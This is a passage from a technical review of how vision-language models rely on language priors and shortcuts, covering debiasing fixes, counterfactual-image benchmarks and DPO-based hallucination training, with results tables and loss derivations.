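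Teney and colleagues, including all three researchers behind this study, later pointed out another possible problem. Only some training questions have human annotations, and the answers to those questions are distributed more like the test set than like the rest of the training set. Part of the gain from HINT and SCR might therefore come from the choice of questions, regardless of the cues. This can't be the full explanation, because the penalty also worked on random samples.

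The human cues helped a little on "other" questions, where SCR scored 48.0% with human cues, 46.4% with reversed ones and 45.1% with random ones. This difference doesn't show up in the overall scores because the reversed and random cues produced larger gains on yes/no questions. Human cues also brought the models closer to relying on the right regions of the image, but not very close. When the models answered correctly, the region that most influenced the answer was among the three most relevant only 29.8% of the time for HINT and 19.8% for SCR.

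RUBi did little to change where models looked, either. Cadene and colleagues measured how well their models' attention maps correlated with human ones; the correlation between different people's maps is 0.623. RUBi raised their baseline's score from 0.431 to 0.443 and lowered UpDn's from 0.449 to 0.446. RUBi's answers were also distributed more like those in the test set. When asked "Is this person skiing?", for example, the baseline nearly always answered "yes", the usual answer in training, while RUBi answered "no" 80% of the time. But a model that had only learned to answer "yes" less often would show the same shift.

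### Tests with other shortcuts

If the fixes had taught models to rely on evidence in general, they should also have helped with shortcuts absent from VQA-CP. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) looked for such shortcuts in VQA v2. Dancette and Cadène had developed RUBi, so their own method was among those they tested.

Researchers searched the training data for simple rules that predict an answer from words in the question and objects in the image. For example, when the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket, the answer is "tennis" 98% of the time. The search produced about 1.12 million rules, and about 90% of them combined words with objects. A model that follows the tennis rule uses the image, since it has to detect the racket, but it still gets the answer wrong when someone asks "What sport field is in the background?"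 and the field is for soccer.

The resulting test, VQA-CounterExamples (VQA-CE), consists of the 63,298 validation questions for which every applicable rule gives a wrong answer. UpDn scored 63.5% on the full validation set but 33.9% on these questions. The table shows how several fixes changed its accuracy. The last two columns are for models trained on ordinary VQA v2.

| Change from UpDn (points) | VQA-CP v2 | VQA-CE | All of VQA v2 validation |
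|---|---|---|---|
| RUBi | +4.5 | −1.7 | −1.6 |
| Learned-Mixin +H | +12.3 | +0.4 | −2.4 |
| Learned-Mixin +H with CSS | +19.2 | +0.5 | −10.0 |
| Random-image penalty | +15.6 | +0.5 | −0.2 |

A gain of 19 points on VQA-CP v2 shrank to half a point on VQA-CE. Part of this drop was to be expected, because a question-only model cannot learn the tennis rule and so cannot steer the main model away from it. But the drop also means the training dealt with one shortcut and did not teach the model to check the image in general. ViLBERT, which was first trained on a large collection of captioned images, scored 39.2% on VQA-CE without any of these fixes, over five points more than UpDn.

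VQA-CE also removes an objection to the earlier results, that VQA-CP is unfair because it reverses the priors. GQA-OOD, a test that Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues introduced in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (2020), removes it too. Models train on GQA, a dataset of real photographs with automatically generated questions, and GQA-OOD leaves its priors unchanged. The researchers grouped the test questions by subject, such as the colour of roses, and kept the groups in which some answers were much more common than others. They scored rare answers, which for roses would include "blue", separately from common ones such as "red".

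| Accuracy on GQA-OOD (%) | Rare answers | Common answers |
|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 42.1 | 49.1 |
| UpDn with RUBi | 35.7 | 40.8 |
| UpDn with Learned-Mixin | 32.2 | 35.9 |
| UpDn with the bias product | 30.8 | 34.5 |
| LXMERT | 49.8 | 57.7 |

All three fixes reduced accuracy on common answers, as expected of methods that remove useful priors, but they also reduced it on rare answers, which they were supposed to improve. When Kervadec and colleagues kept RUBi's question-only part during the test, accuracy returned to 42.1% on rare answers and 49.4% on common ones, so removing that part had taken away something the model needed for both. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Learned-Mixin, which the researchers ran without the +H penalty, but they did so because it performed better on GQA that way. LXMERT, which had no such fix but was pretrained on about nine million image-text pairs, did best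 on both kinds of answer.

Another of their experiments suggests why better vision might help more than training against priors. They gave a model a correct list of the objects in each picture, so it did not have to recognize anything. Its accuracy barely depended on how rare the answer was, whereas the accuracy of ordinary models fell steeply for the rarest answers. Nobody had trained this model to resist its priors, but it apparently relied little on them when the evidence was clear enough.

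In 2022, Si, Meng and colleagues introduced VQA-VS, another benchmark that tests for several kinds of shortcut. Their paper's title, *Language prior is not the only shortcut*, makes the same point as VQA-CE.

### Gains on open-ended questions

Random guessing almost never works on "other" questions because they have too many possible answers, and inverted guessing scored 0.02% on them. Gains on these questions are therefore much better evidence of real improvement, and Teney and colleagues recommended that researchers focus on them. They compared several methods trained and tested only on "other" questions, again using held-out training examples as a check. The methods started from different baselines, so each row gives the scores before and after the method was applied.

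| Accuracy on "other" questions (%) | VQA-CP v2 test | Held-out training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Actively Seeking | 31.1 → 34.3 | 45.5 → 46.8 |
| Gradient supervision | 43.3 → 44.7 | 54.7 → 56.1 |
| Unshuffling | 43.3 → 48.1 | 54.7 → 54.0 |
| Random-image penalty | 46.0 → 48.0 | 59.1 → 56.9 |

Unshuffling gained the most, nearly five points, and lost less than one point on the held-out examples. It is also the method most open to the criticism that it relies on how the test was built, since it works best on VQA-CP when it uses the question types that defined the re-sorting. The random-image penalty, at a lower strength than in the earlier experiments, gained two points and lost slightly more than two.

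The gains from Actively Seeking and gradient supervision are smaller but harder to explain away. Actively Seeking has a system look for additional data to learn from, and gradient supervision trains a system on pairs of similar examples with different answers. Both methods improved accuracy by one to three points, whether or not the common answers had changed in the test set. A bias against the usual answer cannot explain gains in both cases, because it should reduce accuracy in one case by as much as it improves it in the other.

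## How do current models behave when the image contradicts what they know?

When a clear image contradicted a familiar fact, most of the vision-language models that researchers tested in 2025 and 2026 still tended to give the familiar answer. Early VQA systems learned their priors from a single dataset, so researchers could expose those priors by re-sorting the dataset's questions. Current models have learned facts such as the number of legs on a dog from a huge amount of text and images, so researchers have to alter the picture instead.

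A model can give a wrong answer about an altered picture because its perception is weak rather than because its prior is too strong. Training it to rely on the image won't help if it can't detect the relevant detail.

### Familiar things with one detail changed

VLMBias contains 1,392 images, most of which show familiar things with one detail changed. Vo and colleagues used image generators to alter animals and logos, wrote code to draw most of the rest, and rejected unclear images by hand. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

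In a first test on 66 unaltered images, five leading models of spring 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) all identified every subject and gave every usual count correctly. Their average accuracy on the benchmark itself was 17.05%.

| Subject | What changed | Average accuracy, spring 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1 |
| Car and shoe logos | A signature element, such as a fourth Adidas stripe | 6.1 |
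| National flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3 |
| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.3 |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.3 |
| Optical illusions | The true answer, in half the images | 50.9 |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4 |

The overall average overstates how well the models did because it includes yes/no illusion questions, on which guessing scores 50%. Without those questions, the average is 11.4%.

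When models were wrong, they usually gave the answer that is normally true. On the animal images, 94% of the wrong answers gave the normal number of legs. Across all subjects, 75.7% of all answers, right or wrong, matched the one that Vo and colleagues had predicted from the prior. On the grids, no model could know in advance how many dots a particular cell contained, but 56% of the wrong answers fitted the pattern of the surrounding cells. The other 44% did not, so they look more like ordinary miscounting.

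Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and use only what was visible raised average accuracy by just 1.9 points, to 18.9%. Asking them to double-check raised it by 2.7 points.

Removing the background helped much more, raising accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1%. Vo and colleagues cut out the legs or the logo, or redrew the flag or board without its usual surroundings. They concluded that the background had prompted the usual answer. But the share of usual answers fell by 41 percentage points while accuracy rose by only 21, so other wrong counts replaced roughly half of the lost usual answers.

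### Did the models see the extra leg?

The perfect score on unaltered images shows that the models knew the subjects, but not that they could count legs. The high share of usual answers doesn't show whether they could either, because a model that can't see the fifth leg will also answer "four".

Vo and colleagues tested perception more directly in LLaVA-OneVision, a small open model. Like most vision-language models, it has a vision encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model, which uses those numbers to write the answer. They trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones, and it was right 95.3% of the time. The full model, using the same encoder, was right only 49.7% of the time because it answered "four" for 99.4% of the images.

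So the encoder's output contained information that the language model did not use. But the language model had only half a billion parameters, far fewer than the commercial models. The classifier was also trained on thousands of examples of this one distinction, and it could have learned to detect traces of editing, because an image editor had added the fifth legs. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the legs, the full model answered "four" less often, but its accuracy fell to 42.0%.

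Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *VLind-Bench*, separated the causes by giving models easier tests first. One of their images shows the Statue of Liberty holding a sword:

1. Knowledge. The model sees an ordinary picture of the statue and judges, from common sense, whether it holds a torch or a sword.

2. Perception. The model sees the altered picture and judges whether it contains the statue and whether it contains an umbrella.

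3. Willingness to contradict common sense. The model gets the altered picture along with a sentence stating that the statue holds a sword. The instructions tell it to follow the sentence.

4. Language prior. The model gets the altered picture without the sentence, and again judges whether the statue holds a torch or a sword.

Each test has one true statement and one false one, and the model must judge both correctly to pass. The main score counts the fourth test only on cases where the model passed the other three. The models in the table date from 2024 or earlier.

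| Model | Fourth test, all cases (%) | Fourth test, after passing the others (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.4 | 89.8 |
| OmniLMM 12B | 66.4 | 81.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 72B | 46.7 | 58.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 20.9 | 42.0 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 21.0 | 14.6 |

LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP seem equally poor in the first column, but many of LLaVA-1.5's failures came in cases where it had also failed an easier perception test. InstructBLIP did even worse once Lee and colleagues excluded such cases. However, the perception test only checks whether a model can recognize the statue, not whether it can make out the sword, so some of the remaining failures may be perceptual.

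### Correct, usual and other answers

*Seeing What Is Actually There* introduced PriVE-Bench in July 2026. The benchmark classifies answers as correct, prior-following or other. It has 1,469 altered cases in five domains: missing parts of objects, unusual counts, altered logos and monograms on fashion items, unusual features of common objects, and brain scans. In the scans, the tumour region comes from a different type of MRI image than the surrounding tissue, and the model has to notice the mismatch.

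The table gives averages over the five domains. The last column shows how much each model's accuracy changed with whichever of two image aids, a crop or a zoomed panel, worked better for it.

| Model, tested by July 2026 | Accuracy on ordinary images (%) | Altered: correct (%) | Altered: prior-following (%) | Altered: other (%) | Better image aid (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.3 | 46.7 | 51.3 | 2.0 | +4.5 |
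| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7 | 46.6 | 51.0 | 2.3 | +11.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 83.7 | 40.3 | 58.8 | 0.9 | −2.2 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 73.1 | 37.5 | 59.7 | 2.7 | −5.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2 | 30.5 | 61.1 | 8.4 | −0.7 |

Results varied a lot by domain. GPT-5 correctly answered 85.1% of questions about altered common objects but only 15.1% of those about altered counts. On average across the study's eight models, 77.9% of answers about altered counts followed the prior.

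The small share of "other" answers is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that can't see the detail and guesses on a yes/no question will give either the correct answer or the prior one. Accuracy on ordinary images was also well below 100%, and only 53.4% for the brain scans, so some questions were hard for the models even without a conflict. The test was also deliberately hard. Its prompts stated the usual fact before asking the question, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning wherever they could.

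PriVE-Tools, the second part of the benchmark, tests whether a better view helps by giving models images with the relevant region already marked, cropped or shown in a zoomed panel. Averaged over all eight models, cropping lowered accuracy by 0.9 points and the zoomed panel lowered it by 0.2. Both aids helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but most of the open models improved little or got worse. With cropped images, InternVL3.5 38B followed the prior 2.8 points less often, which would look like progress if only prior-following were measured, but its accuracy fell because it gave more unclear or irrelevant answers.

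Magnification didn't help with counting either. Accuracy fell by 3.1 points with the zoomed panel, which suggests that the small size of the detail was not the main obstacle. The drop also seems to conflict with the large gain Vo and colleagues got from removing backgrounds. The results may differ because removing backgrounds hid clues to what the subject was, whereas the prompts in PriVE-Bench had already stated the usual fact.

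### Worked examples in the prompt

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues examined whether a few worked examples in the prompt can correct a model's answers without changing its weights. If they can, the model could probably already perceive what it needed to answer correctly.

Their main test set has 650 ordinary images and 510 altered ones. The questions cover how many legs an animal has, an animal's colour, a traffic sign's shape, the direction an object faces, and the position of one object relative to another. The colour and shape tasks follow ViLP, an earlier benchmark for language priors. Two people who didn't know the intended answers checked every image, and the researchers kept an image only if both chose the intended answer. This removed 426 of the 936 candidate altered images.

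With 16 examples, five models of around 30 billion parameters gained between 9.7 and 30.3 points of accuracy on the full set. Most of the improvement was on altered images. Qwen3-VL 32B gained 15.1 points on those and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on altered images.

Several control conditions narrow the explanation. The table shows how well Qwen3-VL 32B counted legs, on ordinary and altered images together, after seeing different kinds of examples.

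| The 16 examples | Accuracy on leg counting, October 2026 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1 |
| Counting animals' legs | 54.4 |
| Counting plain shapes | 43.5 |
| Counting animals' legs, with blank images | 28.4 |
| Naming animals' colours | 34.6 |
| Naming traffic signs' shapes | 25.2 |

The blank examples had the same questions and answers as the real ones, so neither the answer format nor the extra length can explain the gain. The examples also had to demonstrate counting. Those about colours and sign shapes barely helped or did harm.

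Another possibility is that the examples changed the model's prior. Where possible, half of them showed altered images, which suggests that odd animals are common in this test. By Bayes' rule, that should make a model more likely to answer "five". The plain shapes contained no information about animals and still produced half of the gain, so a changed prior can't explain all of it, but it may explain some of the rest. On leg counting, the model gained 32.6 points on altered images and lost 7.0 on ordinary ones, as expected if it had become too likely to report an unusual number.

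Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment that left the prompt and picture unchanged. Using a tool that translates a model's internal image data into words, they found the image tokens that the tool translated as the animal's identity and blocked the model from using them. Without any examples, Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy on leg counting rose from 32.1% to 46.3%. Blocking the same number of random tokens lowered it to 28.2%. Because the blocking gave the model no new information about the legs, this result is some of the best evidence that recognizing the animal caused many of the errors.

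Giving the model examples did not fix its weak perception. The researchers made 450 images of 8 to 16 plain shapes, for which there is no familiar answer. Sixteen examples had no consistent effect on accuracy, and for some numbers of shapes, such as 10 and 15, the model did worse than with no examples.

### A hint that removed the usual answer

Vo and colleagues reported that examples did not help, but their own results were more mixed. When they gave models two examples, one of a normal animal and one of an animal with five legs, GPT-4.1's accuracy on altered animals rose from 9.5% to 25.3%, while o4-mini's rose only from 0.2% to 1.8%. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results to too few examples and too little variety in the examples' answers.

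In the strongest version of the experiment, Vo and colleagues stated in the prompt that the labels on the two examples were verified and hinted that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs. The share of o4-mini's answers that gave the usual, prior-driven number fell from 97.3% to 13.0%, but its accuracy reached only 8.3%. Nearly four in five of its answers were some other wrong number.

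GPT-4.1's accuracy rose to 60.8% with the same hint, but that doesn't prove it counted the legs. About three-quarters of the test animals were mammals with five legs, so a model could score well by answering "five" whenever the hint appeared. In Wang and colleagues' test, by contrast, the correct answers ranged from one to five and were spread as evenly as possible across the examples.

### More reasoning, better tools, larger models

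Longer reasoning helped with some questions. On VLMBias, the three reasoning models averaged 18.3% accuracy and the other two 15.2%. The gap was much wider for chess and xiangqi pieces, where each reasoning model scored above 26% and the others below 10%. Among the reasoning models, accuracy rose to about 40% as reasoning got longer, then fell. However, the models set their own reasoning length and may have reasoned longest on the hardest questions, so the fall doesn't show that extra reasoning caused mistakes.

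Direct comparisons of models with and without step-by-step reasoning also give mixed results. In Lee and colleagues' study, asking models to reason step by step raised LLaVA-NeXT 72B's score on the language-prior test from 58.6% to 72.8% but lowered OmniLMM's from 81.4% to 50.8%. In Wang and colleagues' study, reasoning helped the small version of Gemma 4 but made no consistent difference to the 31-billion-parameter version or to Qwen3-VL.

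Giving o4-mini general-purpose tools, which let it run code to crop and zoom, raised its VLMBias score on the largest images slightly, from 23.2% to 25.1%. It used the tools for only 30% of the questions.

Models trained to point at objects did much better. Moondream 2B, Molmo 7B and Molmo 72B can mark each object they count with coordinates. They averaged 36.0% on VLMBias overall and 56.4% on the animals, compared with 2.1% on the animals for the commercial models. Moondream, which has only two billion parameters, reached 74.4% on the animals. For counting questions it returned only a list of points, which the researchers counted, so it had less opportunity to repeat a familiar number.

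The Molmo models could choose whether to point, and the wording of the question affected both how often they pointed and how accurate they were. When a question began with "Count", they pointed 63% of the time and had 45.3% accuracy, compared with 39% and 29.5% when it began with "How many". Pointing did not always help, since Moondream scored zero on the patterned grids, but the results show that how a model answers can matter more than its size.

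The evidence is inconsistent on whether larger models answer from prior knowledge more often. On VLMBias, Qwen2.5-VL 72B gave the usual answer 67.9% of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter version did so 52.6% of the time. Vo and colleagues suggest that larger models have stronger priors because they know more. Lee and colleagues found the opposite trend with InstructBLIP, which scored 14.6% with 7 billion parameters and 57.8% with 13 billion. On PriVE-Bench, the larger versions of Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 did better on altered images, but the larger version of Gemma 3 did worse. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues' statements include the unusual answer, so the model only has to accept or reject it, whereas in VLMBias it usually has to produce the number itself.

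Newer models have improved unevenly. By September 2025, GPT-5 had scored 30.7% on VLMBias and Grok 4 had scored 17.7%, compared with 20.3% for o4-mini, the best of the five models originally tested. More than half of GPT-5's lead over o4-mini came from the chess and xiangqi pieces, where it scored 84.7%, compared with 4.8% on the animals.

One result from VLind-Bench suggests that training can matter more than size. OmniLMM, with 12 billion parameters, scored 81.4%, while LLaVA-NeXT, with 72 billion, scored 58.6%. OmniLMM's developers had trained it on preference pairs in which people corrected only the hallucinated parts of an answer. The two models differ in many other ways, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from that training.

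## How does preference training work, and can it succeed without the image?

If the wording alone shows which answer in a preference pair is better, a model can learn to favour that answer without using the image. In one experiment, a model trained on pairs without images did as well as one trained with images. Later methods make this shortcut harder to use, but most still allow other shortcuts.

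### Where the pairs come from

Some pairs come from human correction. For a dataset called RLHF-V, people corrected the errors in a model's answers. In each pair, the corrected answer is preferred and the original is rejected.

Human feedback is expensive, so many projects use another model as the judge. Silkie, a collection of 80,000 pairs, contains answers from 12 vision-language models and feedback on them from the commercial model GPT-4V.

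Other projects insert the errors deliberately. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model describes a picture, and this description becomes the preferred answer. The researchers then choose an object that the description doesn't mention but that often appears alongside the objects it does. Without seeing the picture, the model writes a sentence about this object after a set opening such as "A fork appears". To make the rejected answer, this sentence replaces one in the description.

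The model can also generate both answers in a preference pair. Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, sample two answers about the same picture and run an object detector on the picture. They prefer the answer with the smaller share of mentioned objects missing from the detector's list and discard ties.

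### The DPO loss

Most of this work uses the loss from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). For one image, one question and two answers, it is

loss = −ln σ(β × (change for the preferred answer − change for the rejected answer))

The change for an answer is the natural logarithm of its probability under the model being trained, minus the natural logarithm of its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before training. A change of 5 means the answer has become about 148 times as probable.

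The sigmoid function σ gives the probability that a judge would choose the preferred answer. The weight β sets how much a change in the model's probabilities affects the loss. When β is small, the probabilities have to move further to lower the loss by the same amount, so the model can drift further from the reference. Compagnoni and colleagues found that with a smaller β, the model hallucinated fewer objects, but its descriptions also covered slightly fewer of the objects in the picture.

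The formula comes from an older goal in reinforcement learning, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from the original model. The model maximizes its average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far its probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. For the model that does this best, the reward for an answer is

reward = β × change + β × ln Z

The partition function Z depends on the image and the question but not on the answer, so it cancels when both answers are to the same image and question. The loss then depends only on the probabilities the two models assign to those answers.

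### Lowering the loss without the image

Before training, both changes in log-probability are zero, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of preferred answers by 5 and lowers that of rejected ones by 5, whatever the image. Multiplied by a β of 0.1, the difference of 10 becomes 1. The sigmoid of 1 is 0.73, so the loss falls to 0.31. The model could achieve this by favouring a certain length or tone or, if it trains only on five-legged dogs, by always preferring "five" to "four".

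Now suppose that the same two answers also appear with a photograph of an ordinary dog, and that "four" is the preferred answer there.

| What training changes | Loss, five-legged dog | Loss, ordinary dog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| "Five" up by 5 and "four" down by 5 for both images | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.81 |
| The true answer up by 5 and the false one down by 5 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

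No image-blind change can bring the average below 0.69. If such a change puts m inside the sigmoid for the first photograph, it puts −m there for the second, and the average loss is

½ × ln(2 + e^m + e^−m)

The sum of e^m and e^−m is at least 2, so the average loss is at least ½ × ln 4, or about 0.69. The paired photographs in VQA v2 limited guessing in much the same way. Ordinary preference data lacks these mirrored pairs, so the loss itself doesn't rule out the shortcut.

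### Training with the images removed

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, tested how much the images contribute to preference training. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, on 10,000 pairs from Silkie, once with the images and once without. They tested both versions on MMHalBench, a set of 96 questions about images whose answers GPT-4 grades from zero to six. Ordinary DPO, which includes the images, raised the model's score from 2.11 to 2.28. Training without the images did about as well, or slightly better.

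So the images contributed nothing measurable to this gain. The experiment shows that whatever the model learned from the pairs, it could have learned from the text, but it doesn't show that the model ignored images when it answered questions. The gain was also small, and the test was short and used a single model.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence in *The Devil Is in the Details* that the text in such pairs is often sufficient to identify the preferred answer. They trained reward models, which score answers, on three datasets: VLFeedback (the collection behind the mDPO experiment), RLHF-V, and POVID, which has planted errors. The training loss has the same form as DPO's, with the reward model's scores in place of the changes in log-probability. The table shows how often the models scored the preferred answer higher on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

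| Accuracy (%) | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images in training and testing | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| Images in training only | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |
| No images at all | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |

A model that never saw a picture could pick the preferred answer nearly as often as one that did. Differences in answer length explain only a little of this, because accuracy without images stayed high after Li and colleagues balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. In POVID, they found that the planted errors often came with descriptive details the question had not asked for, so the model could learn to penalize such details without checking them. Some of the text-only accuracy may come from sensible background knowledge, which doesn't require the image either.

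The shortcuts worked poorly on other datasets. The reward models trained with images averaged 91.4% accuracy on their own dataset and 68.1% on the other two. On unfamiliar pairs, their accuracy was also 39.5 points lower on average where a text-only model failed than where it succeeded.

Li and colleagues' remedy resembles the question-only models of early VQA. They train a text-only reward model alongside the main one and give each pair a weight:

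weight = text-only loss ÷ (text-only loss + main model's loss)

Pairs that the text-only model finds easy therefore count for less. Average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 78.5% on the other datasets and fell only from 91.4% to 90.2% on the original ones. This is more encouraging than the results of many early VQA fixes, which improved only on the test they were designed for. The reweighted models were also better at choosing the best of 64 candidate answers in all nine combinations of training dataset and benchmark. But these models only judge answers, and a model that writes them would still have to learn from those judgements.

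### Comparing images as well as answers

Wang and colleagues' own method, mDPO, adds two terms to the DPO loss. The first compares the same answer with two different images:

image term = −ln σ(β × (change with the true image − change with a damaged image))

Both changes are for the preferred answer. The damaged image is a random crop covering less than 20% of the original. Because the answer is the same on both sides, any change that doesn't depend on the image cancels out and leaves this term at 0.69.

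The second term, called the anchor, corrects a side effect of DPO. The ordinary loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so a model can lower it by making the preferred answer less probable, provided that the rejected one falls further. Changes of −5 and −15 give the same loss of 0.31 as changes of +5 and −5. The anchor discourages this:

anchor term = −ln σ(β × change for the preferred answer with the true image)

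With β at 0.1, the anchor term is 0.97 for a change of −5 and 0.47 for a change of +5. A model can lower it without using the image, so only the image term blocks the text-only shortcut.

Wang and colleagues tested the two terms separately on Bunny. Object HalBench, the second benchmark in the table, counts how many of a model's detailed picture descriptions mention an object that isn't in the picture.

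| Training | MMHalBench score (0–6) | MMHalBench answers with hallucinations (%) | Object HalBench descriptions with hallucinated objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.11 | 58 | 43.0 |
| DPO | 2.28 | 56 | 44.3 |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53 | 40.3 |
| DPO and image term | 2.50 | 48 | 34.3 |
| DPO and both (mDPO) | 2.96 | 42 | 27.0 |

The image term helped more than the anchor, but more than half of the improvement in the MMHalBench score appeared only when the two were combined. This may be because, without the anchor, the model can satisfy the image term by making the answer less probable with both images, as long as the probability falls further with the damaged one.

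About half of mDPO's lead over DPO on MMHalBench came from questions with a false premise, such as a mention of an object that isn't in the picture. The average score on these questions was 1.50 with DPO and 4.17 with mDPO. A model normally has to look at the picture to correct a false premise, but its score would also improve if it had simply become more inclined to contradict questions.

### Noticing that an image is damaged

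The image term rules out changes that ignore the image, but a model can still satisfy it by using the image only superficially. Suppose a model learns to recognize heavily cropped pictures and lowers the log-probability of every answer about them by 10. The image term falls to 0.31, although the model has learned nothing about how many legs the dog has.

Wang and colleagues' tests suggest that the difficulty of the comparison matters. When they used a random image instead of the crop, 40.7% of the descriptions on Object HalBench contained hallucinated objects, compared with 27.0% for the crop. They attribute this to random images being too easy to identify.

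Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) made this objection directly in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, arguing that a model can learn to reject unrealistic images without examining the details that the answer describes. Their method, S-VCO, instead uses two intact images, each with its own correct answer. For instance, one might show a dog and the other a cat in the same scene. Training makes the dog answer more probable with the dog picture, and less probable with the cat picture, than with no picture. It does the same for the cat answer with the images swapped. A model that lowers the probability of every answer when shown one of the pictures therefore does better on one half of the comparison and worse on the other.

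The training images come from existing datasets of image pairs that differ in an object, an attribute, a count or a left-right position. Wu and colleagues filtered all but the left-right pairs, keeping those that were similar in overall content but clearly different in visual detail. On one 7-billion-parameter model, S-VCO improved results on a range of benchmarks by an average of 8.6%, compared with 6.0% without the swapped half.

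The data mattered as well as the loss. On the same model, ordinary DPO did not change overall performance with 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback, but improved it by 4.7% with the new pairs. mDPO improved it by the same amount with the new pairs. Some of the benefit credited to a new loss may therefore come from training on answers that differ in something visible.

### Two images in one prompt

Comparing images also creates a mathematical problem. In ordinary DPO, the partition function Z cancels because both answers share an image. Two different images each have their own Z, so the difference in reward contains an extra term, β × ln(Z for the first image ÷ Z for the second). Roughly speaking, the rewards for the two images start from different zero points. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for effectively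 treating this term as zero for every pair.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, avoid the problem by putting both images into the same prompt, with an instruction to respond based on either the first or the second. The preferred answer changes with the instruction, but the two answers in each comparison share the same input, so Z cancels. They also train on each image separately with ordinary DPO, preferring one answer for the original picture and the other for its partner. This second part is structured like the example of the two dogs, so no image-blind change can bring its average loss below 0.69.

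It is unclear how much the mismatch in Z matters in practice. In a controlled comparison, models trained by comparing images scored lower than models trained by comparing answers. The gap was 1.97 points when the second image came from an image generator and 0.56 points when it was an edited copy of the first. But the two kinds of training differ in more than Z, so the mismatch may not explain the whole gap. In the same study, mDPO, which includes the mismatched term, still did better overall than ordinary DPO on both models tested.

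Deng and colleagues also tried to make the pictures in each pair differ only in the relevant detail. A newly generated picture often differs from the original in style and background, so they had one model plan a small edit to the original, often one that made a hallucinated detail true, and another carry it out. On a standard measure of image similarity, the edited pictures scored 94.7 against their originals, compared with 72.9 for generated ones. During training, the model had more trouble picking the preferred answer for the edited pairs than for the generated ones.

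Even these mirrored pairs do not guarantee that the model relies on the right detail. The model must distinguish the two pictures to reduce the loss, but it could do so from traces of the editing. If edited pictures usually contain the details that models tend to hallucinate, a model could learn to report those details whenever it detects an edit.

### Pairs that the model might have written

Another line of work concerns where the answers come from. On-policy answers are ones the model being trained could plausibly have written, usually because researchers sampled them from it. Off-policy answers come from another source, such as a person or a stronger model, and the model being trained would rarely write them.

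Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* that DPO learns little from off-policy preferred answers. Suppose an expert's answer has a log-probability of −60 under the reference model, while the model's usual answer has −20. Training raises the expert's answer to −30 and leaves the rejected answer unchanged. With β at 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05, and later updates from this pair shrink to about a tenth of their original strength. Yet the expert's answer is still about 22,000 times less probable than the usual one, so the model will almost never write it.

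Yang and colleagues go further and conclude that a model can never learn an answer to which the reference model gives almost no probability, because the KL divergence would become infinite. Strictly, the divergence is infinite only if that probability is exactly zero. Language models give every possible answer at least a little probability, so the divergence from learning such an answer is large but finite.

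The other sources of pairs have weaknesses too. Planted errors may not be ones the model makes, and two answers sampled from the model may share the same hallucination. To address this, Yang and colleagues have GPT-4V correct the model's answers with as few changes as possible, then train the model to imitate the corrected answers before DPO begins. This training makes the corrections close to on-policy, and the resulting model serves as the reference for DPO.

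Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, compared on-policy and off-policy data more directly. They sampled five answers to each question from the model and used a trained classifier to find those with hallucinations. Both answers in each on-policy pair came from these samples, while the off-policy version replaced the preferred answer with the reference answer from the original dataset. All versions started from a model already trained for one round on off-policy data.

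| Second round of training | Object HalBench descriptions with hallucinated objects (%) | MMHalBench answers with hallucinations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 50 |
| Off-policy preferred answers | 24.3 | 48 |
| On-policy preferred answers | 13.7 | 34 |
| On-policy, without filtering the questions | 19.0 | 65 |

On-policy answers did better on both benchmarks, but off-policy answers still halved the hallucination rate on Object HalBench, so the claim that models cannot learn from them is too strong. The last row shows that the labels also matter. In that version, Yu and colleagues kept questions for which all five answers contained hallucinations or none did, which they had removed for the other on-policy version. Some preferred answers then contained hallucinations, and the MMHalBench result was worse than with no second round.

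On-policy pairs don't remove the text-only shortcut either. Two answers from the same model can differ in length or caution, and a judge that checks for unsupported objects will tend to prefer the more cautious one. The model can then lower its loss by becoming more cautious about every image.

### Making pairs by changing the image

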